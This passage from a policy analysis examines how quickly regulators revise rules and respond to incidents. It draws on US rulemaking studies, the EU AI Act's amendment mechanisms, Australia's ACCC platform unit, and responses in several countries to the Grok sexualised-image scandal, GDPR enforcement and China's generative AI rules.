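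Larger samples give quite different results. *In Search of Slowness* (2012), by Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, reviews Jason and Susan Yackee's work on 14,495 federal rules that agencies started between 1988 and 2006. Most took well under two years from the published proposal to the final rule. After allowing for deadlines and differences between agencies, the Yackees found that review by the White House budget office was associated with faster completion for most rules and added delay only to a small group that had already become stuck. They suggest that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will read.

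*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covers every notice-and-comment rule that the Interior Department proposed or issued between 1950 and 1990. It compares the years before 1976 with the later years, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified. The department kept issuing large numbers of rules fairly quickly, and the paper finds the evidence for ossification mixed and mostly weak.

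The law professor Richard Pierce wasn't persuaded. His reply, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, cites the many specialists on particular agencies who consider the problem serious. Their testimony is some evidence, but specialists tend to remember the rulemakings that went badly. The statistics can understate the problem because they give a change to a road sign the same weight as a limit on silica dust.

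Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting. The Yackees' main figures count from the date an agency publishes its proposal. Only 39 of OSHA's 93 months fell between the proposal and the final rule, so counting this way would leave out more than half the time. A study of rules also leaves out cases where an agency refused to make one, as the FEC did.

The slower figures are probably the better guide for contested rules. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (Legal Planet, 2016) reports that a rule takes over four years on average when the agency publishes an advance notice, which asks for information before the agency has a proposal. The article acknowledges that the notice may cause the delay or may only be a sign that the rule was difficult. A first American regulation on frontier AI would surely be difficult, so planners should expect it to take several years, while later technical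 amendments might take one year.

Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts had set deadlines for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Some of the difference has other causes, because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from certain procedures and probably sets deadlines for rules it particularly wants. Still, the Yackees also found that rules with deadlines finished sooner, and Brazil's electoral court moved fastest when a vote was near.

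Emergency powers can be less useful than they look. OSHA may issue a temporary standard for an urgent hazard without the usual steps, but at the time of GAO's report, OSHA had not done so since 1983. It had found it too difficult to compile the evidence the statute requires. A legislature that gives an AI regulator emergency powers should check whether officials could meet the legal test in the first weeks after an incident, when they know least.

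### Rules built to be revised

OSHA's oldest standards show that an agency can adopt a rule quickly and then leave it unchanged for decades. The 1970 Act required OSHA to adopt existing industry standards within two years and allowed it to do so without public comment. GAO found that the vast majority of these standards had not changed since, despite large advances in machinery. The Act did not require OSHA to review them. The Clean Air Act does require regular review of certain pollution limits, and environmental officials told GAO that this requirement helped them set standards.

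A *scheduled review* obliges an authority to look at a rule but not to change it. An *expiry date*, often called a sunset clause, is stronger, because the rule lapses unless somebody acts. It is also riskier. A deadlocked commission could let a good rule lapse, and companies may put off expensive changes if they expect the rule to expire soon. Renewal can also become routine. The SEC extended the pilot for its price bands six times before making the plan permanent in 2019.

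In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term *planned adaptation* for programmes that revise rules when new knowledge appears and also take steps to produce that knowledge. The price bands are an example. In 2019 the exchanges wanted narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of trading, to prevent trades at mistaken prices. Their historical data suggested that interruptions in that period might quadruple, but they predicted that traders would adjust. The SEC couldn't test this prediction beforehand, but it approved the change, and the exchanges committed to analysing the results in a later annual report. They must also publish quarterly statistics and, if the SEC asks, a report after any significant market event.

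Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study adaptive regulation, distinguish adjustments made automatically by formula from those officials decide on after a review. The older market-wide circuit breakers were partly automatic, since the New York Stock Exchange reset their trigger levels every quarter from the average value of the Dow Jones index. An automatic adjustment has almost no lag and gives officials no discretion to abuse, but it can only respond to quantities that someone thought to measure. No formula written in 2021 could have led the EU to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act.

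A legislature can also put a threshold in a statute and let a regulator change it. This suits numbers that go out of date quickly, and it keeps most of the statute stable for companies that have to plan. Cohen and colleagues want American regulators to have a broader tool, which they call policy sandboxes. Unlike ordinary regulatory sandboxes, these would be experiments in stricter oversight, with settings that officials could adjust as they learned.

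### Schrepel's test of European digital law

Thibault Schrepel measured how many of these features the EU has used by checking eight digital laws it adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria. The criteria included whether a law requires officials to collect data on its effects, what triggers a revision and who can start one.

The laws provide fairly well for observation but badly for turning observations into changes. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* compares this to an immune system that detects pathogens but can't make antibodies. About three quarters of the laws require some data collection, and most schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Only the Digital Services Act requires anything like continuous monitoring, and only of the largest platforms. Six of the eight say that the European Commission should act "where appropriate" or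 "where necessary", without defining a threshold that would oblige it to act. In all eight, only the Commission can begin a revision.

The diagnosis is useful, but the study measures what the laws provide for, not how quickly anyone revises them. Many of the reviews haven't happened yet, and the Cyber Resilience Act's first is due in 2030. The Commission's monopoly also isn't specific to these laws, because the EU treaties generally give it the sole right to propose legislation. A defined trigger has drawbacks too. If a set number of reported incidents forced a review, companies would have a reason to report fewer and campaigners a reason to report more.

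### How the AI Act is meant to change

The AI Act spreads its requirements over several legal forms so that some can change faster than others. The Act sets general duties, and the Commission can amend parts of it by *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses, which includes certain uses in hiring and education. Article 7 lets it add uses and remove those that no longer pose significant risks, although Schrepel writes that it can only add them. The Commission can also change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and its provider therefore has extra duties.

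Every year the Commission must consider whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing, and every four years it reviews other parts of the Act. The AI Board, which represents the member states, can recommend amendments. But the definition of an AI system and the list of banned practices can change only through full legislation, which took about three years for the original Act. If another product didn't fit the Act's basic categories, as happened with ChatGPT, the Commission couldn't revise them through a delegated act.

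Codes of practice are faster because they can be updated without new legislation. The AI Office can invite the developers of general-purpose models to help write a code and encourage them to update it, which gives developers a say in the rules meant to restrain them. A developer may refuse to sign, but must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties, so the code has more force than ordinary guidance.

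The Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, which are supposed to supply evidence for revising the other layers. Companies have been wary. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* reports that they fear taking part wouldn't protect them from penalties under other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices. They also have few examples of successful collaboration to reassure them. If the firms with the most interesting problems stay out, regulators will learn mainly about the easy cases.

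The Act's own delays arose largely in its *harmonised standards*, which were meant to keep the technical detail flexible. European standards bodies write them and the Commission approves them. In January 2026, well over a year after the Act became law, the Commission still had not approved the standards that companies needed for particular sectors. The Act required high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but developers had no approved test for either. Companies signed a letter asking the EU to postpone the Act's application.

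The Commission announced its revision of the Act in autumn 2025, before most of the scheduled reviews had produced any evidence. An institution can evidently move quickly without the triggers Schrepel wants, but then the best-organised complainants may decide what it changes.

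## Permanent units and temporary task forces

Regulators can base a revision on evidence only if somebody gathers it and keeps it until the rule can be changed. Governments give this job to several kinds of body. A *standing unit* is a permanent team, with its own staff and budget, that works on one problem, such as the market power of online platforms. A *task force*, such as the White House's Super Intelligence Force on AI, is a team that an authority convenes for an event or a limited job. An *advisory board* is made up partly or wholly of outsiders and can recommend changes but not order them. In a *forum of regulators*, agencies exchange information while each keeps its own powers. Australia's competition, media, privacy and online safety regulators have a forum for digital platforms, and in June 2026 they signed a memorandum on sharing information, according to AdNews' *Regulators join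 forces on digital platform oversight* (2026).

### What a permanent team keeps between incidents

A task force usually writes a report before it disbands, but the report seldom records which explanations its members tested and dropped, or whom to contact at a company about a particular set of data. A standing unit keeps the people who know these things. In the speech *A complementary regulatory regime for digital platforms*, the enforcement commissioner of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) describes drawing on expertise that colleagues had built up over six years of work on platforms. The commissioner had joined only 14 months earlier, after 24 years as a partner in commercial law firms.

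Memory of past cases is most useful against a company that changes its methods. The ACCC explains in Australia's OECD note, *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), that a platform may drop one practice when a regulator acts and then get the same result another way. The regulator may miss the new practice, or have to bring a new case on different facts. Officials who worked on the first case should recognise the new practice sooner.

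A unit's access to data depends more on its legal powers than on whether it is permanent. The ACCC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions, and a task force inside the agency could use the same power. But a team that has studied a company for years knows which documents to ask for.

The usual evidence that preparation helps comes from banking. Authorities improvised when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but they handled Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 with procedures they had already prepared. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, considers the later case much more orderly and argues that digital regulators also need skilled supervisors and standing arrangements. But Silicon Valley Bank was much smaller than Lehman, which probably explains some of the difference. The comparison also concerns emergency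 response, which an authority can do well without changing any rule.

### From task force to permanent team

Setting up a permanent team can be quick and cheap. In February 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a Technology Task Force of about 17 lawyers (FTC, 2019). It moved them from other parts of its competition bureau and added a technology fellow to help with technical questions. The FTC modeled the task force on a team it had formed in 2002 to revive its scrutiny of hospital mergers. That team later became one of the agency's most active divisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *The FTC Tech Task Force*.

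The technology team became permanent even sooner, after about seven months, when the FTC (2019) turned it into the Technology Enforcement Division on 1 October 2019. The announcement quoted "a rose by any other name", which suggests that nobody expected the work to change much. Starting with lawyers borrowed from other divisions let the agency try out the team before committing to it, though those divisions had to do without them.

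The team's job was to enforce existing law, so a better understanding of the industry would lead to lawsuits more often than to rules. Its tasks included reviewing completed technology mergers. In December 2020 the FTC brought the best-known case of that kind, against Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A federal judge ruled against the agency almost five years later, in November 2025, and a permanent team can do little to shorten court proceedings.

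A standing unit inside a body that makes its own rules should do better. For the 2020 municipal elections, Brazil's electoral court (TSE) started a programme against disinformation, which it made permanent in August 2021. In March 2024 it opened a centre to coordinate this work with other public bodies and the platforms. The court still has to renew its contacts with companies, and in July 2026, shortly before the campaign began, it signed partnerships with platforms for that year's elections (TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026)).

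It is hard to tell how much the permanent programme contributed to the court's rules. For the 2024 elections the court also used something closer to a task force, a study committee of two justices and eight other members. It set up the committee in December 2023 and in February 2024 passed the regulation containing its first rules on AI. Kira, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), some of whom had served on the committee, reviewed the regulation in *Current Challenges in Digital Elections*. They advised the court to define "deepfake" precisely, consider extending some rules to the period before the official campaign, and commission a public assessment of how the regulation had worked.

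Both gaps they identified mattered eight months later in the dispute over the Bolsonaro avatar. The court already had the advice when it revised its rules in March 2026, before the dispute, and could have acted on it then, so a longer institutional memory might not have helped.

### Fourteen reports and one missing law

Australia offers the best test of whether a permanent unit speeds up learning, because its unit did the research it was supposed to do. In December 2017, the government asked the ACCC to examine digital platforms. The ACCC's July 2019 report recommended a standing branch to watch these markets. Five months later, the government promised A$26.9 million for one (Australian Treasury, 2019), spread over four years according to Government News.

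From 2020 the Digital Platforms Branch ran a five-year inquiry, reporting every six months on subjects such as app stores, private messaging and search engines. The ACCC published the last report in June 2025, after eight years of work on platforms. Clifford Chance's *From Inquiry to Action* (2025) counts 14 reports and 35 recommendations across the agency's three inquiries in that time.

The reports contain the kind of evidence that legislators often lack. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining ACCC* that more than 90 per cent of the display advertisements traded through the supply chain the agency studied in 2020 passed through at least one Google service. Intermediaries kept at least 27 per cent of what advertisers spent there. The ACCC also found that Google had 94 per cent of the Australian search market in August 2024, the same share as in September 2021. Finding that the share had not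 changed required repeated work, since a single inquiry could have measured it only once.

Parliament acted on some of this work and not on the rest.

| Subject | What the ACCC found or recommended | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for news | Unequal bargaining power between platforms and publishers, 2019 | Bargaining code in 2021 and a levy law in 2026 |
| Advertising technology | Power to write rules for the sector, 2021 | No law |
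| Scams on platforms | Compulsory duties for platforms, 2022 | Scams Prevention Framework, 2025 |
| Competition among large platforms | Binding codes for each type of service, 2022 | Consultation, but no bill |
| Manipulative sales practices | General ban, repeated in 2025 | Bill that would apply from July 2027 if passed |

The 2026 levy falls on large search and social media companies that don't reach enough agreements with Australian news businesses (IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*). The scams law covers banks, telephone companies and platforms, and the ACCC regulates the platforms (Australian Government (2025)). The bill on sales practices would restrict subscription traps and hidden fees, among other things (JD Supra's *Australia’s Digital Economy On Notice* (2026)).

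The branch spent most effort on the law that is still missing, which would let the government designate the most powerful platforms and bind them to codes, for example on favouring their own products over rivals'. Ministers agreed in principle in December 2023, 15 months after the recommendation, and consulted on the details from December 2024 to February 2025. By September 2026, four years after the recommendation, they had not introduced a bill. An ACCC official confirmed in the spring that the scheme was only a proposal (Sinha (2026), in *Australia's digital platforms regime yet to be legislated, regulator says*).

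The branch could do little about this delay. The ACCC cannot impose the proposed codes without a new Act, and for most breaches of existing law it must ask the Federal Court to set a fine. A standing unit shortens the time it takes to notice and explain a problem, but in Australia most of the delay came afterwards, while the decision was with ministers.

American trade pressure may explain some of the hesitation. UTS (2025), an Australian university, called the scheme's future uncertain in February 2025, while the Trump administration was objecting to foreign levies and rules that affected American technology companies. But the government went ahead with the news levy, which falls mainly on the same companies, so trade pressure can't be the whole explanation. News publishers had a direct financial interest in the levy, and few people will defend scammers. The benefits of a general competition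 scheme are spread much more thinly, which may be why it had fewer insistent supporters.

Meanwhile, a private lawsuit led to a court order on app stores, which the Treasury had named among the first candidates for the new scheme. The video game company Epic Games sued Apple in 2020. The Federal Court of Australia decided in 2025 that Apple had broken competition law, and settled the remedy in *Epic Games Inc v Apple Inc (No 2)* (2026). Apple must allow rival app stores from 1 March 2027 unless an appeal or an extension delays the order (Tsai, *Australia*, 2026). The case took six years, and the order binds only Apple.

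The branch may still have been useful. Without it, the scams law might have come later or been worse, though there is no way to test this. Its research could also save time later, because officials writing codes for app stores or advertising would not have to begin with a new inquiry, but that advantage shrinks as the reports age and the people who wrote them leave.

### How governments end permanent bodies

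The ACCC's Big Tech team once had more than 30 economists, lawyers and technical experts, but by late 2025 it was down to about ten, according to two unnamed people quoted in ChannelNews' *Australia’s Big Tech Watchdog Team Faces Shutdown Within Weeks*. Former members had moved elsewhere in the public service or joined technology companies. The government had extended the team's original four years of funding by only two, and the money was due to run out at the end of December. The team survived in some form, since Rijo lists it among the ACCC's teams in September 2026.

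So the branch was meant to be permanent, but its funding was temporary. The ACCC itself is much better protected, because state governments take part in appointing its commissioners and a federal minister can't easily replace them. But a minister who wanted less scrutiny of platforms could get it by letting the branch's funding run out.

The American Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. The Biden administration created it in 2022 to review major cyberattacks and security flaws. It was a continuing board of officials and outside experts that could only make recommendations, rather than a standing unit. It worked fairly fast. Its first report, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, came out in July 2022, about seven months after the flaw became public. In April 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 Chinese intrusion into American officials'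 email.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The board had recently begun investigating how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon hacked nine American telecommunications firms, and its future role was unclear, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The department told the dismissed members they could reapply (Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*).

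When the members were dismissed in the middle of an investigation, they took with them the knowledge that a continuing body is supposed to preserve. If the department later appointed new members, they would have to learn the case, much as a new task force would.

Putting a board into statute may not prevent this. Blad (2025), in *Trump Admin. Axes Newly Created School Safety Board*, reports that the administration also disbanded a school safety panel three months after it first met, even though Congress had written the panel into law. Requiring a board by law doesn't help much if the government can dismiss all its members. Fixed terms and several years of guaranteed funding would make dismissal harder, though a legislature could still repeal both.

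### Capture, loyalty to old rules and drift

Permanent units have drawbacks even when they survive. One is capture, in which officials come to see a problem as the companies do because they depend on them for information and perhaps for their next job. The departures from the Australian team show that the temptation of an industry job is real, though they don't show that anybody went easy on a future employer. A compulsory waiting period before officials can join a company they have regulated would reduce the risk, but it would also make specialists harder to recruit. The legal reporting duties and disclosure standards that Paech prefers would help with the dependence on companies for information, because officials who can demand it don't have to stay on friendly terms to get it.

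Governments can capture these bodies too. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former member of two of the department's other advisory committees predicts that the new members will tell the department what it wants to hear. A board that reviews government failures as well as corporate ones would be especially vulnerable to such capture.

A standing unit may also defend rules it helped to write. The ACCC recommended platform codes in 2022 and was still recommending them in 2025. It may well have been right, but a team that has argued for a policy for three years is badly placed to notice when it is out of date. For this reason, Kira and colleagues' advice to the Brazilian court is useful: an assessment that the court commissions and publishes would let outsiders check whether its rules worked. The permanent staff would supply the enforcement records.

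Drift is harder to judge. In 2020 the Australian government directed the ACCC to study services including search engines, social media and online marketplaces (ACCC, *Digital platform services inquiry 2020-25*). By the final report the branch was also examining cloud computing and generative AI (ACCC, *Regulatory reform in digital platform markets is needed to improve competition*). Some of this drift was desirable, since ChatGPT did not exist when the inquiry began. But ten people can't follow every new technology, and a unit that tries will know less about the problem it was set up to solve.

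A written list of subjects keeps a unit focused, provided that ministers update it. A forum can take on problems that span several agencies. In its final report, the ACCC asked the government to make the regulators' forum permanent and to direct the ACCC to keep monitoring emerging technologies, according to the law firm Maddocks. Another safeguard is to give the unit an expiry date, so that somebody has to decide whether it is still needed. But if its funding expires on the same date, its best people may leave before anyone decides.

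## Fast and slow regulation of digital platforms compared

Regulators are hard to compare because they rarely face the same incident. In January 2026 many did, when people used the chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images.

### Six responses to the Grok images

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a separate app and through its account on X, Musk's social network. X users asked that account to undress people in photographs, and the resulting images spread on the network. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

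The table gives lags in days from 25 December 2025. A study by the research group AI Forensics covers posts from that date onwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. People may have misused Grok earlier, but an earlier start date would lengthen every lag by the same amount.

| Jurisdiction | First order or formal investigation | Lag | Power used | General rule that followed | Lag |
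|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Notice to X, 2 January | 8 | Threat to end X's immunity for what users post | Amended internet rules, 20 February | 57 |
| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | 16 | Digital safety and pornography laws | None known | – |
| Malaysia | Block, 11 January, after earlier notices | 17 | Regulator's power to restrict access | None known | – |
| United Kingdom | Investigation, 12 January | 18 | Online Safety Act | Ban on tools for making intimate images, 29 June | 186 |
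| California | Investigation, 14 January | 20 | Deepfake pornography law and others | None known | – |
| European Union | Investigation, 26 January | 32 | Digital Services Act | Ban added to the AI Act, due to apply from 2 December | 342 |

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok. If these count as first steps, all six jurisdictions had started within three weeks, and their first steps differed less than they seem to. The jurisdictions differed much more in what their officials could do next.

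Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Indonesia's communications ministry used digital safety and pornography laws (NextShark, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Elon Musk’s Grok over explicit AI deepfakes*). Malaysia's regulator had already demanded stronger safeguards, but the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator described its block as "preventive and proportionate" while legal processes continued (The Nightly, *Malaysia and Indonesia block Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok*). Officials in both countries cut off the service before anyone had ruled on whether the companies had broken the law. On 1 February, 22 days after its block, Indonesia announced that it would restore access on conditions, because X had promised in writing to follow Indonesian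 law (date from Digital Policy Alert, *Indonesia*).

Ofcom has no such power. It must gather evidence, send the company a provisional decision and consider the reply before making a final one. Only a court can order internet providers to block a site, and Ofcom can request this only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. On 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom said it was now deciding whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X had meanwhile changed its systems to keep pornography from children and from users who hadn't proved their age, so the investigation had some effect before Ofcom reached a decision.

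Ofcom has learned from its own procedure that even an interim court order takes about as much evidence as a full one, as its head of online safety explained in a letter to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a platform to act in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards.

It is hard to say whether the blocks worked better than the investigations, because X faced both within days, along with pressure from India and California. By 15 January, five days after Indonesia's block and three days after Ofcom opened its case, X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. After these measures, Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to a Reuters finding cited by The News International.

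### Most of the rules were already on their way

European and British law already contained rules that might have prevented the scandal. The Digital Services Act required X to assess and report on the risks of Grok's new functions before deploying them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The British Act likewise requires an updated risk assessment before any significant change to a service. If X skipped these steps, enforcement failed, and a new rule would not fix that.

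But the British Act also had a gap. It covers services on which users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom could investigate images that Grok posted on X, but Ofcom (2026) announced on 3 February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app. Paech would address gaps like this by regulating services according to what they do and the risks they create, so that an agency can extend the rules itself. Ofcom instead had to wait for a new statute. The government promised on 16 February to bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The law that followed on 29 April only gave ministers the power to do so later, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*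 (2026) explains.

That law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, also made it a crime to make or supply a generator of intimate images. The offence depends on whether a reasonable person would think the tool is supplied for that use. Apps that exist only to "undress" people clearly qualify. Grok is a harder case because people use it for many other things, although xAI advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content. A supplier can also avoid conviction by proving it took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who hadn't consented. It will remain uncertain whether the ban covers Grok, which caused the scandal, until a court decides a case.

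The ban did not originate with Grok either. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers who proposed the ban, credited a government strategy on violence against women and girls and an amendment by a member of the Lords. Ministers had published the strategy a week before Christmas. The separate offence of creating such an image took effect on 6 February but came from an Act that Parliament had passed in June 2025.

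Ofcom's own new measure had a similar history. From 30 September 2026, its codes of practice recommend that certain services use *hash matching*, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known images. Ofcom had consulted on this in June 2025, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026). Hash matching should help victims whose images keep reappearing, but it does little about an image that a chatbot has just created, because nobody has yet recorded its fingerprint.

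India had published draft rules on synthetic content in October 2025. The final version cut the time platforms have to remove non-consensual intimate images from 24 hours to two. CalMatters (2026) reported that California's law on deepfake pornography had taken effect only two weeks before the attorney general used it against xAI. Work on the 2024 American ruling on AI voices in robocalls had also begun before the incident it responded to.

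The EU's ban seems to be the only rule in the table that lawmakers conceived after the incident. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to revise the AI Act contained no ban on these tools. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added one after the Grok images appeared, and agreed on the package in May 2026. The ban has the longest lag in the table, even though lawmakers could attach it to a bill already under negotiation. The lags for India and Britain therefore make both countries look faster at learning than they were.

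### Google Shopping and the Digital Markets Act

The Grok cases lasted months, but European competition cases against large platforms have lasted much longer. On 30 November 2010 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. It spent several years discussing remedies that Google offered, found them inadequate, and sent formal charges about the shopping service in April 2015. On 27 June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival services equally. Google appealed to both EU courts and lost its last appeal in September 2024.

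Part of the delay came from what the Commission had to prove. The EU's general competition law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, but it doesn't list every abuse. The Commission had to define the relevant markets, prove that Google dominated one of them, and show that its conduct could harm competition. Its decision then bound only Google, and only for one service. Another platform that ranked its own products first could argue that its market worked differently, and the Commission would have to start again.

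The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, moved most of this work to the start. The Commission now designates a company as a *gatekeeper* mainly based on its size, using thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. A gatekeeper must follow a list of duties, including a ban on ranking its own services above rivals' similar ones. The Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove harm in each case, and the gatekeeper must show that it complies. The Commission must also try to decide within 12 months whether a gatekeeper has broken a duty.

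Enforcement seems to have become faster. The Commission opened its first investigations under the Act on 25 March 2024 and fined Apple and Meta 13 months later, on 23 April 2025, compared with 79 months for Google Shopping. The cases differ, though, and the Commission already knew both companies well. The new case most like Google Shopping, on whether Google still favoured its own services in search, had reached only preliminary findings after a year.

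The faster cases also came only after a long wait for a general rule, the Digital Markets Act. The first gatekeepers had to comply with it from 7 March 2024, more than 13 years after the Commission opened the Google case. The Act took so long partly because the Commission first tried to settle the question through a single case, and did not propose the Act until December 2020.

Under the Act, the Commission can apply what it learns about familiar services more easily than what it learns about new ones. After a market investigation, it can refine many of the existing duties by delegated act. But the Act applies only to listed types of service, such as search engines and app stores, and adding a type requires new legislation. Chatbots are not on the list by name. If one became as important as a search engine, the Commission would have to fit it into an existing category or ask legislators for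 a new one.

### Privacy cases that wait for one authority

Enforcement of European privacy law was delayed for a different reason. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, assigns each cross-border case to a lead authority in the country where the company has its main EU office. For many American technology companies this is Ireland, so a complaint filed in Vienna may go to Dublin. This arrangement was meant to spare companies from answering to every national authority separately.

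The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute. The GDPR set deadlines for these later steps but none for the investigation.

| Irish case | Start | Final decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: children's data | September 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years |
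| WhatsApp: what it told users about their data | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| Facebook and Instagram: legal grounds for personalised advertising | May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |

These cases ended in large fines and probably took longer than typical ones. The longest also shows the benefit of letting other authorities object. In October 2021 the Irish authority proposed to accept Facebook's argument that its contract with users justified the advertising, and to fine the company at most €36 million for not explaining this clearly. Other authorities objected, and the board overruled the Irish view. The final fine on Facebook was €210 million. Without the other authorities, the case would have ended about a year sooner, with a result the board considered wrong.

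Italy's privacy authority used the same law to issue an order within days. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, and on 30 March the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It did not have to wait for a lead authority, because OpenAI had no main office in the EU then. The company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, made several changes and restored it on 28 April. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Italian order came much earlier in the process than the Irish decisions and was only provisional. But it shows that the GDPR's substantive rules did not make the Irish cases slow.

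In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets a deadline for investigations. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 27 in complicated cases. It must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can raise disagreements before it finishes the draft. The Facebook draft took 40 months, 13 months longer than even the extended limit. The new rules will apply from April 2027, nearly nine years after the GDPR took effect.

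### China's rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It and six other government bodies issued the final version in July. The rules took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft and 258 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, almost two years later. The CAC was reacting to a new kind of product more than to any one incident, so this is an example of fast rulemaking but only loosely one of learning from incidents.

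The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was fast partly because it didn't need a vote in the legislature. Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information set broad duties and leave agencies to write the detail. The CAC had also already regulated similar technologies, with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 and rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023, and it could reuse the system for registering algorithms. It is also an office of the Communist Party, so it doesn't have to persuade an independent parliament or a political opposition.

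The consultation was short but changed the rules. The draft required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. In the final version, the CAC asks companies to take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. It also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public in China. The CAC called the final rules "interim measures", which suggests it expected to revise them.

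The rules left companies with little legal certainty. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that damages the country's image, but this wording is too vague to show which answers are acceptable. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment. Chinese standards officials published detailed tests only in February 2024, six months after the rules took effect. Companies needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse. The tests also limited unnecessary refusals, presumably because cautious companies would otherwise block too much.

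The main harm to users is to free expression, since the forbidden subjects include much criticism of the government. Clearer tests don't reduce that harm, and may only make censorship more consistent. Chinese courts offer little protection, because they can review an agency's decision in a particular case but can't annul a rule of this kind. The CAC saved some of its time by skipping steps that elsewhere would have given people a chance to stop it.

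### What the comparison can show

These cases can't show how fast regulators usually act. Most are well known because they were unusually fast or slow, which exaggerates the differences, and they end in different outcomes, such as a block, a fine or a rule. The six jurisdictions in the Grok episode were at least responding to the same incident, but their responses were not independent, because each could read about what the others had done and X was answering all of them at once.

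Comparisons within one legal system are more useful, because they keep much of the politics and culture the same. In three such comparisons, institutional design or existing powers affected how quickly or how widely regulators could act. The Commission enforced both competition law and the Digital Markets Act, and it decided faster under the Act, which did not require it to prove harm afresh in each case. The Irish and Italian authorities applied the same privacy law, and Italy acted sooner when it had no lead authority to wait for. Ofcom could investigate Grok on X but not most of what the standalone app did. Political will can hardly explain this difference, since the same officials were dealing with the same images in the same month.

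Political will matters too, and Ofcom's codes give a rough idea of how much. In June 2025 Ofcom consulted on a package of measures that included hash matching. In February 2026 it decided to bring hash matching forward to May and leave the other decisions until autumn. The powers and the consultation were the same, so giving hash matching priority probably saved several months. It still took 15 months from consultation to come into force. Political will can also decide whether there is a law at all. In Australia, years of evidence about platform competition produced no law because ministers never introduced a bill.

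The size of a country's market seems to affect whether services comply more than how fast regulators act. Malaysia has about an eighth of Indonesia's population and blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did. But when Ofcom pressed smaller services to deal with non-consensual images, several blocked British users, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). A service is less likely to abandon a market as large as the EU. Fines are also hard to collect. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million under the Online Safety Act, and two providers had paid a total of £135,000. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily, because they tend to have assets in Britain that Ofcom can pursue.

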